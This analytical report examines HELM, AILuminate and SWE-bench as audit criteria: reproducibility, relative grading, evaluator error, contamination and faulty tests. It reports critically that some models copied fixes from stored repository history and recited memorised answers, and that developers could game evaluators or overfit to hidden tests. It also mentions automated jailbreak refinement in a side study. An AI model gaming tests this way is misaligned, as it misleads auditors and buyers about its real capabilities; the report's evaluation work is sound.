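1. download the configuration file run_entries_safety.conf and the display file schema_safety.yaml from HELM's public code repository;
2. run the command helm-run with the model's name, one trial, a limit of 1,000 items and a priority setting of 2, which selects the entries to run;
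3. run helm-summarize to calculate the scores, and helm-server to view them as a leaderboard.

The same page lists the settings for the other leaderboards. They show that Classic went from three trials to one at v0.2.4, before Lite existed, so even two Classic scores may not be comparable.

The instructions don't give the package version that produced each leaderboard, which matters because of changes like the one to chat templates. Several entries also set a limit called NUM_EVAL_INSTANCES, while the command uses one called MAX_EVAL_INSTANCES. Anyone who adds those lines to the example script without noticing the mismatch will keep the script's limit of 1,000 items. That is the intended limit for HELM Safety, but the limit should be 10,000 for MMLU and 100 for ToRR, a test of reasoning about tables. Outsiders also cannot rerun the whole leaderboard for MedHELM, the medical suite, because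 some of its data is available only to particular organisations.

Rerunning an evaluation also requires the same system. For the first Capabilities leaderboard, CRFM ran "Turbo" versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which the hosting company Together AI had compressed with a proprietary process. An auditor who downloads Meta's original files has a slightly different system and may get a slightly different score.

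Differences between harnesses can be much larger. CRFM compared its scores on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge scenario, with those on two other leaderboards. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9% on HELM, 62.8% on MMLU-Pro's own leaderboard and 47.9% on OpenLLM. If a criterion required "60% on MMLU-Pro" without naming a harness, the same model would pass on the first two leaderboards and fail on the third.

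Because CRFM published the prompts and the models' answers, an auditor can often check an old score without running the model. Recalculating the score from the stored answers would expose an error in the arithmetic, such as the one with ties, even after the developer has withdrawn the model. Recalculating would not show whether the model would give the same answers again.

Outside checks are especially useful when a partner has an interest in the result. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) presents a leaderboard that CRFM built with the company Arabic.AI, whose model ranked first. CRFM disclosed the partnership, and readers can inspect the models' answers or rerun the tests.

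### What maintenance mode allows

HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, less than six months after HELM Arabic came out in December 2025. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the code and leaderboards remain available, but CRFM will add no new features to the software and no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Volunteers maintain the project and may fix significant problems when they have time. There is no schedule for new versions of the package.

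CRFM expects the core software to keep working for a long time. It is less confident about individual scenarios and models, because many depend on interfaces that outside companies control. A company may change its interface in a way that breaks HELM's code, or withdraw a model. The policy therefore recommends that users test whether their scenarios and models are fit for use.

Earlier release notes show that the scenarios needed upkeep even when HELM had active support. The maintainers repaired a download link for the question set TruthfulQA, and made their own copy of another scenario's source files after it broke. They also disabled an automated check of the MATH scenario, which is part of Lite, because of a copyright takedown.

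CRFM still welcomes contributions of "notable" scenarios and models. A scenario counts as notable if it is widely adopted, has appeared in a peer-reviewed venue or is of significant interest to a particular community. The ban on new evaluations does not cover contributed scenarios, because a scenario is code in the package that anyone can run, while an evaluation is a result on an official leaderboard. If a hospital group contributes a well-known medical test and the volunteers accept it, every HELM user can run that test, but the official leaderboards will not show the results. Volunteers can also add support for a new model without putting it on a leaderboard.

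The front page of Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* has a notice about maintenance mode at the top. Further down, CRFM still describes the official leaderboards as showing results for "recent models", which could mislead a hurried reader because the last releases of Safety and Capabilities date from November 2025.

### When a criterion names a HELM leaderboard

Suppose a contract requires a mean score of at least 0.65 on "the current HELM Capabilities leaderboard". The drafters probably expected CRFM to keep testing new models and replacing saturated scenarios, but v1.15.0 was the last release and so remains the current leaderboard. A system from 2026 cannot comply if the contract requires an official listing. If the contract requires only the score, the developer or the auditor has to run the test.

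Either can do so under ISAE 3000, but the report should describe the result as a score obtained with HELM's software, since CRFM did not produce or publish it. It should also give the package version, configuration file, settings and exact evaluator models. A sensible first step is to test a model that already has a published score. If that model scores 0.62 on the leaderboard and 0.55 on the auditor's machine, something in the set-up has changed, and the new system's score may be wrong for the same reason. An open-weight model is best for this check because the auditor can keep a copy.

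Evaluator models are harder to preserve. Two of the five Capabilities scenarios use the average mark of three judges, and two of the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are available only while their providers offer them. CRFM used several judges partly so that an answer could still be marked if one judge failed on it. If a provider withdraws a judge, the average of the other two is a different measure, and the 0.65 pass mark may become easier or harder to reach. HELM Safety is more exposed because four of its five tests depend on GPT-4o and one other judge.

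A suite that still runs can become a worse audit criterion if nobody revises it. Most of HELM's questions are public and will keep leaking into training data. MLPerf has working groups that decide when to drop a benchmark, but nobody has committed to doing this for HELM. CRFM has not declared any of these leaderboards unfit for audits, so they are not deprecated, and an auditor who waits for an official warning may never get one. Auditors therefore have to check for contamination and saturation at each audit and, if the criterion has become unsuitable, say so in the conclusion.

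Someone else could take over HELM, because its licence lets anyone publish a modified copy, or fork, provided that they credit HELM and do not claim Stanford's endorsement. But a contract that names Stanford's leaderboard does not automatically cover a fork, whose maintainer may choose other scenarios or judges. The parties can avoid a dispute by agreeing at the outset who will choose a replacement if the maintainer stops, and by saving the files they need while they are still online. They may not find every old version in one place later. A public directory at Stanford NLP, for instance, has results for only four versions of HELM Safety, the latest being v1.7.0.

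## How AILuminate grades systems and replaces its prompts

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots maintained by MLCommons, which also runs MLPerf. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and is building a system to replace them as they become less useful. HELM's questions, by contrast, are mostly public, and nobody has committed to replacing them. AILuminate reports results as grades from Poor to Excellent so that people without technical training can decide whether to buy or release a system. MLCommons sets most grades by comparison with other systems, so a contract that required "at least Good" would not set a fixed standard. Auditors also cannot run the official test themselves.

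### The prompts and the evaluator

MLCommons launched AILuminate version 1.0 in December 2024. The working group behind it includes academics, civil society representatives and engineers from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025).

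*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's design, which covers 12 hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy violations, and intellectual property violations. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice given without a disclaimer, are harmful only in some settings.

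For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, with 1,000 per category in each set. It drew both sets at random from the same pool, so a system should score similarly on both. It calls the practice prompts public, but for v1.0 it posted only a tenth of them openly and supplied the rest on request.

Each prompt is a single message from a user who either asks outright for something harmful or tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. AILuminate does not test long conversations or expert attackers, who are much more successful. In a side study for v1.0, the company PRISM Eval refined attack prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Very Good or Good grades for several leading models in ordinary use, but every model it covers did worse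 under deliberate attack.

In v1.0, an ensemble of evaluator models checked whether each response broke the rules. To train the ensemble, MLCommons had three people label each response in a sample of responses to practice prompts, and used the majority label. It then tuned the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible. MLCommons keeps the models, the training data and the rule for combining verdicts secret. A developer with a copy of the ensemble could install it as a filter to block every response it would mark as a violation. The developer's chatbot would then get a perfect score, even though the ensemble misses some harmful responses.

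Before the official test, developers can practise with an open evaluator on their own machines or by sending responses to MLCommons' private one. Either way, they see how the evaluator classified each practice prompt. They can therefore learn a good deal about how it marks, although insideHPC reports that no tested model gets advance access to the evaluator. After the official test, the developer gets only a grade report, which doesn't list the prompts the system failed.

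### A grade that moves with other systems

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the standard. For every grade except Excellent, MLCommons divides that percentage by the violation rate of a reference system.

| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
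| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

To set the reference rate, MLCommons takes the two safest systems it has tested that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It uses the higher of their two violation rates, so at least two small open systems always get a grade of Good or better.

Suppose the reference rate is 4% and a chatbot's is 2.4%. The chatbot is at 0.6 times the reference and gets a Good. In the next release, safer small models bring the reference rate down to 1.5%. The chatbot still violates the standard 2.4% of the time, but that is now 1.6 times the reference, so it gets a Fair and no longer meets a contract that requires Good.

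The published v1.0 results suggest that such a shift could happen quickly. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, four of the 15 English-language systems were Very Good, eight were Good, two were Fair, one was Poor and none was Excellent. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, was one of the four rated Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. If a second small open model had matched its rate, the reference rate would have fallen by at least half, and any system that had equalled the old reference rate would have dropped to Fair or Poor.

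MLCommons wants the standard to rise in this way. The grades suit a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is competitive today, but they make an unstable pass mark. MLCommons may have encouraged people to use them as one, because its answers to common questions about v1.1 describe Good both as a "competitive" level of safety and as the "minimum acceptable level". Only the first description fits the formula, which includes no judgment about what is acceptable.

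Relative grading can keep grades comparable when the prompts change. If harder prompts double every system's violation rate, each system's ratio to the reference system stays the same, and so do most grades. This works only if the same small models set the reference rate for both releases, and MLCommons' definition allows those models to change. The Excellent grade lacks this advantage because its limit is fixed at 12 violations in 12,000 responses, however hard the prompts are.

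### How much the evaluator matters

Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to catch violations, so the ensemble also flags many acceptable responses. Ghosh and colleagues use the two error rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for each score. The resulting band can span several grades and is wider for less safe systems.

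They argue that the reference system largely corrects for false alarms, since the evaluator overstates the reference's violation rate too, but this is only partly right because false alarms also push the ratio towards 1. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard 2% of the time and the reference 1% of the time. The true ratio is 2, which is Fair. If the evaluator wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses from both, the measured rates are about 4% and 3%, so the ratio falls to 1.3 and the chatbot gets a Good.

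*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much scores depend on the choice of evaluator. Messing collected four models' responses to 36 AILuminate demonstration prompts, which left 141 items after three refusals. Three evaluator models marked each item repeatedly, using several wordings of the instructions. Overall differences between the evaluators accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected them for 12.4%. Using three evaluators and three wordings instead of one of each would nearly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

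These percentages do not apply directly to official grades, because Messing did not use MLCommons' private evaluator. They also do not show which evaluator is most accurate, which would require human labels. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work, though the findings are hardly favorable to its test.

Most responses in Messing's sample were plainly safe, and the evaluators disagreed mainly about the remaining 6%. This makes simple agreement rates misleading, because two evaluators that each flagged a random 6% of responses would agree 89% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that evaluator models are fairly consistent with themselves but disagree substantially with one another about what is safe. Replacing even a consistent evaluator may therefore change the scores.

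MLCommons has apparently made such a replacement. According to a footnote in Messing's paper, a single deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained itself has graded responses since v1.2. A deterministic evaluator always gives the same response the same grade, which makes scores easier to reproduce. But if a single evaluator is too strict or too lenient, there are no others to offset its errors, and Messing recommends averaging across several. Specialised training may have made the new evaluator more accurate than the old ensemble, but that does not make v1.1 and v1.2 scores comparable.

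MLCommons keeps the responses from official tests for purposes such as validating its evaluators, so it could measure the effect of the switch by running the new evaluator on the old responses and publishing how many grades change. An auditor with a client graded under both versions should ask for that comparison.

Even the test software's defaults can change the evaluator. In version 0.5.1 of ModelGauge, an earlier testing tool, MLCommons replaced the first Llama Guard with Llama Guard 2 as the default evaluator. It also changed how the tool formatted prompts for the older model and warned that this might affect results. The demonstration version of AILuminate still uses Llama Guard, so an auditor who runs it gets a result from a different evaluator and should not report that result as an AILuminate grade.

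### When a result becomes obsolete

MLCommons ties every official score to a specific release and one exact system, but does not say how long a score stays valid. If the developer changes the system prompt, a filter or even the temperature setting (which controls how random responses are), MLCommons considers the result a different system under test. This is stricter than common usage, in which people speak of "GPT-4o" as one thing, but the v1.0 results support it. Mistral Large was rated Good with its developer's output filter and Fair without it.

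Anyone who publishes an AILuminate result must give the release number. Once MLCommons has deprecated that release, the publisher must also state prominently that the result is "obsolete" and unfit for judging safety or making decisions. Anyone who runs a release that is already deprecated may publish the result only in a scientific publication that also reports results from the newest release, and may otherwise use it only for internal development. For any breach, even an accidental one, MLCommons can restrict the offender's use of its trademarks, correct the record publicly or ban the system permanently.

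This is much clearer for an auditor than HELM's position, since nobody has declared HELM's old leaderboards unfit for anything. A criterion that names a deprecated AILuminate release is unsuitable because the maintainer says so. But the rule also prevents an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot has become less safe from publishing a new result from last year's release in an ordinary audit report, even though the comparison would be useful. In practice, the auditor could not obtain that result without help from MLCommons, which holds the prompts and the evaluator. MLPerf's working groups, by contrast, can consider a new run of a retired benchmark when they check an old claim about a Preview system.

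The rule works only if readers can tell which release is current, and MLCommons' website makes that difficult. Its FAQ describes v1.1. In June 2026, its product page still described Safety v1.0 and an ensemble of evaluators, and listed Chinese both as part of the safety test and as still in development. The French results page is numbered 1.0, says it covers English and contains a limitation left over from v0.5. None of these pages mentions v1.2. An auditor should therefore get the release number, the evaluator's version and a statement of whether the release is deprecated directly from MLCommons.

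### Replacing prompts as they wear out

In April 2026, MLCommons announced the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which is meant to replace prompts when measurements show they have stopped working, without waiting for a scheduled revision.

The replacement process would start with statistics for each prompt. A prompt that every system handles safely no longer helps distinguish between systems, and one whose results closely match another's adds little. MLCommons plans to detect such prompts with methods based on item response theory, which estimates how difficult each prompt is and how well it separates systems. It would retire these prompts and replace them with reserve prompts. After each change, it would recalculate the set's balance across hazards, difficulty and language, and commission new prompts to fill any gaps.

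| | In v1.0 | Under the planned system |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Reserve prompts available | Statistics determine when a prompt leaves |
| Balance | 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set | Recalculated after every addition or removal |
| Authors | Three main contracted suppliers | Staff, members' volunteers, approved members of the public and hired specialists |
| Human review | As staff saw the need | A tracked share of prompts in each hazard category |
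| Records | Details such as the source, the language and any use of a language model | Who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why MLCommons included it |

Most of the right-hand column is still planned. MLCommons said in April that it was building the first working parts during 2026 and that a paper on the full technical framework was forthcoming. The statistical part looks feasible, since Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, have already fitted item response models to eight other safety tests and 192 language models.

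Better records would show whether language models helped produce AILuminate's prompts, which is unclear now. MLCommons describes its 24,000 v1.0 prompts as "human-authored". But Ghosh and colleagues asked suppliers to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt, and a later paper with several of the same authors lists AILuminate among tests that deliberately use language models to produce data. A prompt generated by a language model may be unusually easy or hard for models in the same family.

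Choosing prompts for how well they distinguish between systems could also make the test less useful to an auditor. If every chatbot refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions, that prompt doesn't help rank them, but an auditor still wants to know whether a chatbot refuses it, particularly after an update. MLCommons could keep a fixed group of basic prompts and report those results separately.

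Rotation will also change the raw scores. When harder prompts replace ones that no system fails, a chatbot's violation rate will rise even if the chatbot has not changed.

MLCommons has promised to note prompt changes in each release. If it replaces prompts often, keeping that promise will require frequent releases, and a grade could become obsolete within months. If it changes prompts within a release, two systems with "v1.3" grades may have answered different prompts. Dated sub-releases, with a table like MLPerf's showing which ones are comparable, would avoid both problems.

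MLCommons also plans to send prompts to human reviewers when the evaluator is unsure. It cites Messing for the claim that disagreement over individual items causes 44% to 61% of the variance. In Messing's paper, however, that disagreement accounts for only 16.7%, and the larger share comes from some evaluators being stricter overall. Human review of difficult cases addresses disagreement over items, but correcting for differences in strictness requires recalibrating the evaluator against human labels.

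MLCommons sends its prompts through channels that the system's provider has approved, because thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account would set off abuse detection. This is sensible, but the provider may then be able to recognise the test. If the approved channel also bypasses protections that apply to ordinary users, the graded system differs from the one on sale. The auditor should ask the provider to confirm in writing which filters were active during the test.

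### BenchRisk and its score of 75

To support its claim that AILuminate will last, MLCommons cites a score from BenchRisk, which rates tests on their safeguards against misleading users. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced BenchRisk in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They identified 57 ways a test can fail and 196 measures against them from 26 tests, and sorted the failures into five dimensions, including longevity, which covers failures that develop over time.

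Every failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1. A test earns points for measures that reduce either one. For example, letting developers run the test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. A maintainer who refuses to run it on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and earns the test 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each dimension and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

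AILuminate scored 75 for longevity. The private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test used in competitions, scored 52, and no other test scored more than 28. The median was 5.5, which MLCommons reports as 5. AILuminate's lowest score was 51, for comprehensiveness.

At least six of BenchRisk's 11 authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper, although MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent. McGregor and colleagues began BenchRisk's list of failures with MLCommons' own v0.5 test, extended it while working on v1.0, and only then turned to other organisations' tests. They mark the tests that share authors with BenchRisk and acknowledge that their method probably favours the tests they examined first. They also accept maintainers' statements about their own practices without requiring evidence.

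The score therefore measures the precautions that maintainers say they take, and nobody yet knows how well it predicts how long a test stays useful. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly results rose on seven tests, and concluded that the sample was far too small to show whether the two were related. In an early version of the questionnaire, attached to the v1.0 paper, AILuminate's maintainers said that they periodically introduced new prompts and compared results on new and old ones. More than a year later, MLCommons was still building the system to do this routinely. It may have used a manual process in the meantime, but an auditor should ask for records of it before relying on the score of 75.

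The large gap between AILuminate and most other tests is still believable even if McGregor and colleagues aren't neutral. It mostly reflects whether the questions are public, and anyone can train a model on public questions.

### Hidden prompts and available criteria

Under ISAE 3000, the people who use an assurance report must have access to the criteria. For AILuminate, they can see the hazard definitions, the guidance on what counts as a violation, the grade formula and 1,200 sample prompts, but not the official prompts or the evaluator.

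MLCommons replies that the method should be open even though the prompts have to stay private. It proposes to earn trust with documented criteria, decisions that outsiders can audit and public rules for adding and retiring prompts. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, also recommends keeping the content private and the design public. It gives the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose questions are secret while the College Board publishes its specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Other safety testers also keep their items private, including the security company Gray Swan in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

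AI tests need more secrecy than the SAT because SAT candidates forget most of the questions, while an AI provider can record every prompt it receives. MLCommons asks providers not to record or train on AILuminate prompts, but outsiders can't easily check whether they comply. Limiting the number of official attempts matters as much as hiding the prompts, because developers can overfit to a hidden test using only their scores. Competitors submitted about 10,000 entries to the private ARC-AGI test over four years, and its maintainers suspect that people overfitted to it this way.

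Secrecy is most defensible for the prompts, because readers can understand what the test measures from the definitions and samples. It is harder to accept for the evaluator, because its verdicts determine what counts as a violation of the written standard in practice, and Messing's results suggest that another evaluator could produce a noticeably different score. MLCommons has a good reason to keep the evaluator private, but it could still publish the evaluator's error rates for each release, hazard and language, and let an independent auditor compare a sample of the verdicts with human labels under a confidentiality agreement.

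Independent inspection would also help with conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues warn that an organisation that both designs a private test and sells services around it may favour its clients. MLCommons is a non-profit, but AI developers help to design AILuminate, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. MLCommons says that it uses several outside prompt suppliers and that developers have little long-term incentive to cheat. The argument about incentives is weak because a developer that needs a "Good" grade to win a contract has a strong short-term incentive to cheat. Developers can also prevent results from being published. On the French results page, MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers had prohibited testing or asked it to omit their results.

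An auditor without access to the prompts and evaluator can attest that MLCommons gave a system a particular grade under a particular release. To attest that the system meets the safety standard, the auditor would need evidence that the evaluator applies the standard correctly. A contract is safer if it specifies both a grade and a maximum violation rate under a named release and evaluator, because a change in the reference system does not affect the violation rate.

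## How SWE-bench Verified was withdrawn after contamination and faulty tests were found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers have used since 2024 to compare coding models. OpenAI created it with the researchers behind an older test, SWE-bench, and in February 2026 advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it. But OpenAI could only withdraw its own support. The maintainers still host Verified, and other developers went on citing it. MLCommons can declare an AILuminate release obsolete, but nobody has that power over Verified.

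### Hidden tests and the 2024 repair

Each SWE-bench task is based on a real problem reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system under test gets the report and the project's code from before the fix. It must edit the code to solve the problem without seeing the tests that will grade its solution.

The harness then runs tests that fail on the original code and should pass if the edit solves the problem. It also runs tests that already passed, to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

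The tests come from the same code submission as the original fix, so they sometimes check details that only the programmers who wrote the fix knew. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the software library scikit-learn, where a user had reported that a setting had no effect. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the project's programmers agreed on in a later discussion. A model that made the setting work without adding that message would fail.

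OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them found a serious fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague problem descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. It also worked with the SWE-bench team on a new harness, because some tests had been failing only due to how the machine was set up.

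GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase is because Verified has a larger share of quick tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing faulty tasks raised the score too.

Developers soon routinely reported Verified scores when they announced new models. OpenAI also used Verified in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. In 2024, it was one of several tests for whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy, and OpenAI reported scores of about 41% for its o1 models. The results of such tests can affect whether a model is released, because under the framework's second version, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

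Test errors have different consequences for a safety team checking for dangerous capabilities than for a buyer. If the test fails valid solutions, the model looks less capable than it is, which could falsely reassure the safety team. If the model has memorised the answers, it looks more capable than it is, which would make the safety team too cautious but lead a buyer to pay for skills the model lacks.

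### What the audit of February 2026 found

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation into whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

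They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks.

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation that the description did not mention. One task imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a submission that had fixed three.
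- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI found faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks it audited, which it had picked because o3 had trouble with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied that percentage to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not review the other 362 in this audit. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least some solutions, so a fault rate near 59.4% among them is unlikely. Still, 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

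Tests can also be too easy to pass, which is hard to detect by examining only tasks that a model fails. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. This doesn't mean that half of the solutions failed to work, and the AI agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer would. But a buyer who expects a model that scores 60% to resolve 60% of their problems without further work will be disappointed.

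Three reviewers had passed each of the 82 faulty tasks in 2024. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Olivia Watkins explained that faults are much easier to find when a reviewer can study a capable model's failed attempt. Models in 2024 were too weak to produce many useful attempts. Expert review before release is therefore not enough, and maintainers need to review the tasks again as models improve.

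### Memorised fixes

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not specified in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. One evaluator model graded how much each target model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in the strongest cases. All three models had memorised some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the task's description. Claude quoted, word for word,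 a comment from code that another fix had removed, and Gemini recalled details of a task's description and fix from its ID alone.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points that added to its score. An auditor therefore cannot correct an old score for contamination.

In its April 2026 system card (a safety and performance report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how much memorisation had affected its own models' scores. It used a Claude model to compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution had been memorised, then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus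 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that Mythos Preview might have memorised some of the harder tasks.

The check supports the claim that Mythos Preview codes better than Opus 4.6, but it gives less support to Mythos Preview's actual score of 93.9%. At that score, the model fails about 30 tasks per run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty, even if all its failures were among them. It may have memorized the unstated requirements or guessed them from the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The stall in scores at around 80% ended within two months of OpenAI's notice.

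Ofir Press (2026), a SWE-bench co-author, rejects the idea that public data makes the benchmark invalid, pointing out that models scored close to 0% at first. This is a good argument against the claim that publishing an answer guarantees that models will memorise it, but he does not rebut OpenAI's evidence that particular later models could recite the answers.

### SWE-bench Pro and its own audit

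OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks in public, held-out and commercial sets, according to the software company Tessl. Most published scores use the 731 public tasks, which cover four programming languages. Pro's tasks are larger than Verified's. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

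Scores on Pro were much lower at first. The table uses figures from Anthropic's system cards of April and June 2026, where the Gemini scores come from Google or public leaderboards.

| Model | Verified | Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
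| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The difference between Verified and Pro scores shrinks as models improve, so an auditor cannot convert one into the other by subtracting a fixed number. A contract that required 80% on Verified would need a new pass mark for Pro.

SWE-bench Pro also had faulty tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task was to add a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so a model could pass without adding the feature.

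In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history. Maintainers can fix this fault in the harness without changing any tasks, as Epoch AI does by deleting the later history before it runs Verified.

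OpenAI published its own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July, a date given by the software company Verdent. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

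This estimate covers the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified, but it omits any faults that the filter missed, because the engineers did not review the other 445 tasks. The filter may be most likely to miss lenient tests, since a task that models pass attracts less suspicion. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

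By then the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that score passes about 587 tasks. Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, there were only 531 that OpenAI did not classify as broken, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks.

OpenAI did not name a successor this time. It called for experienced developers to write new tests specifically for evaluating models, because code from public projects was never meant for that purpose.

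### Who could deprecate Verified

OpenAI had a good claim to act as a responsible body because it had paid for the 2024 review and its staff had designed Verified with two of SWE-bench's original authors. It limited its conclusion to measuring progress in autonomous software engineering when developers launch leading models. For that use, an auditor can reasonably call Verified deprecated. It is not retired, and OpenAI's notice does not rule out using it to check, for instance, whether an update has made a small model worse.

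OpenAI also competes with the companies whose scores it was questioning, so an auditor who relies on the notice should disclose that conflict of interest. The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, but the evidence for one is weak. OpenAI published examples of contamination in its own model, and Latent Space noted that OpenAI was recommending a replacement on which it was well behind the leaders.

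The maintainers did not follow OpenAI. In November 2026, SWE-bench's website still listed Verified without a warning, and its news section did not mention the February notice. The benchmark's original creators may not have agreed that it was saturated. According to Latent Space, they put the saturation threshold at 87–95%, when most leading models were scoring about 80%.

Other organisations' responses varied. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Epoch AI labels Verified "Flawed" but still runs it. Steel.dev, a company that compiles leaderboards, lists Verified scores reported by Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu, though some of these scores may predate the notice.

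Anthropic cited OpenAI's concerns in April but kept reporting Verified. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again described the tasks as "each verified by human engineers as solvable", four months after OpenAI's engineers had disputed that for 82 of them. For a memorisation check, the card referred readers to the April card, which had examined an earlier model. Anthropic kept Verified, but it left out MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images, because many of the images were in its training data. It also planned to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, a science test, because of saturation. It scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and 95.5% on Verified.

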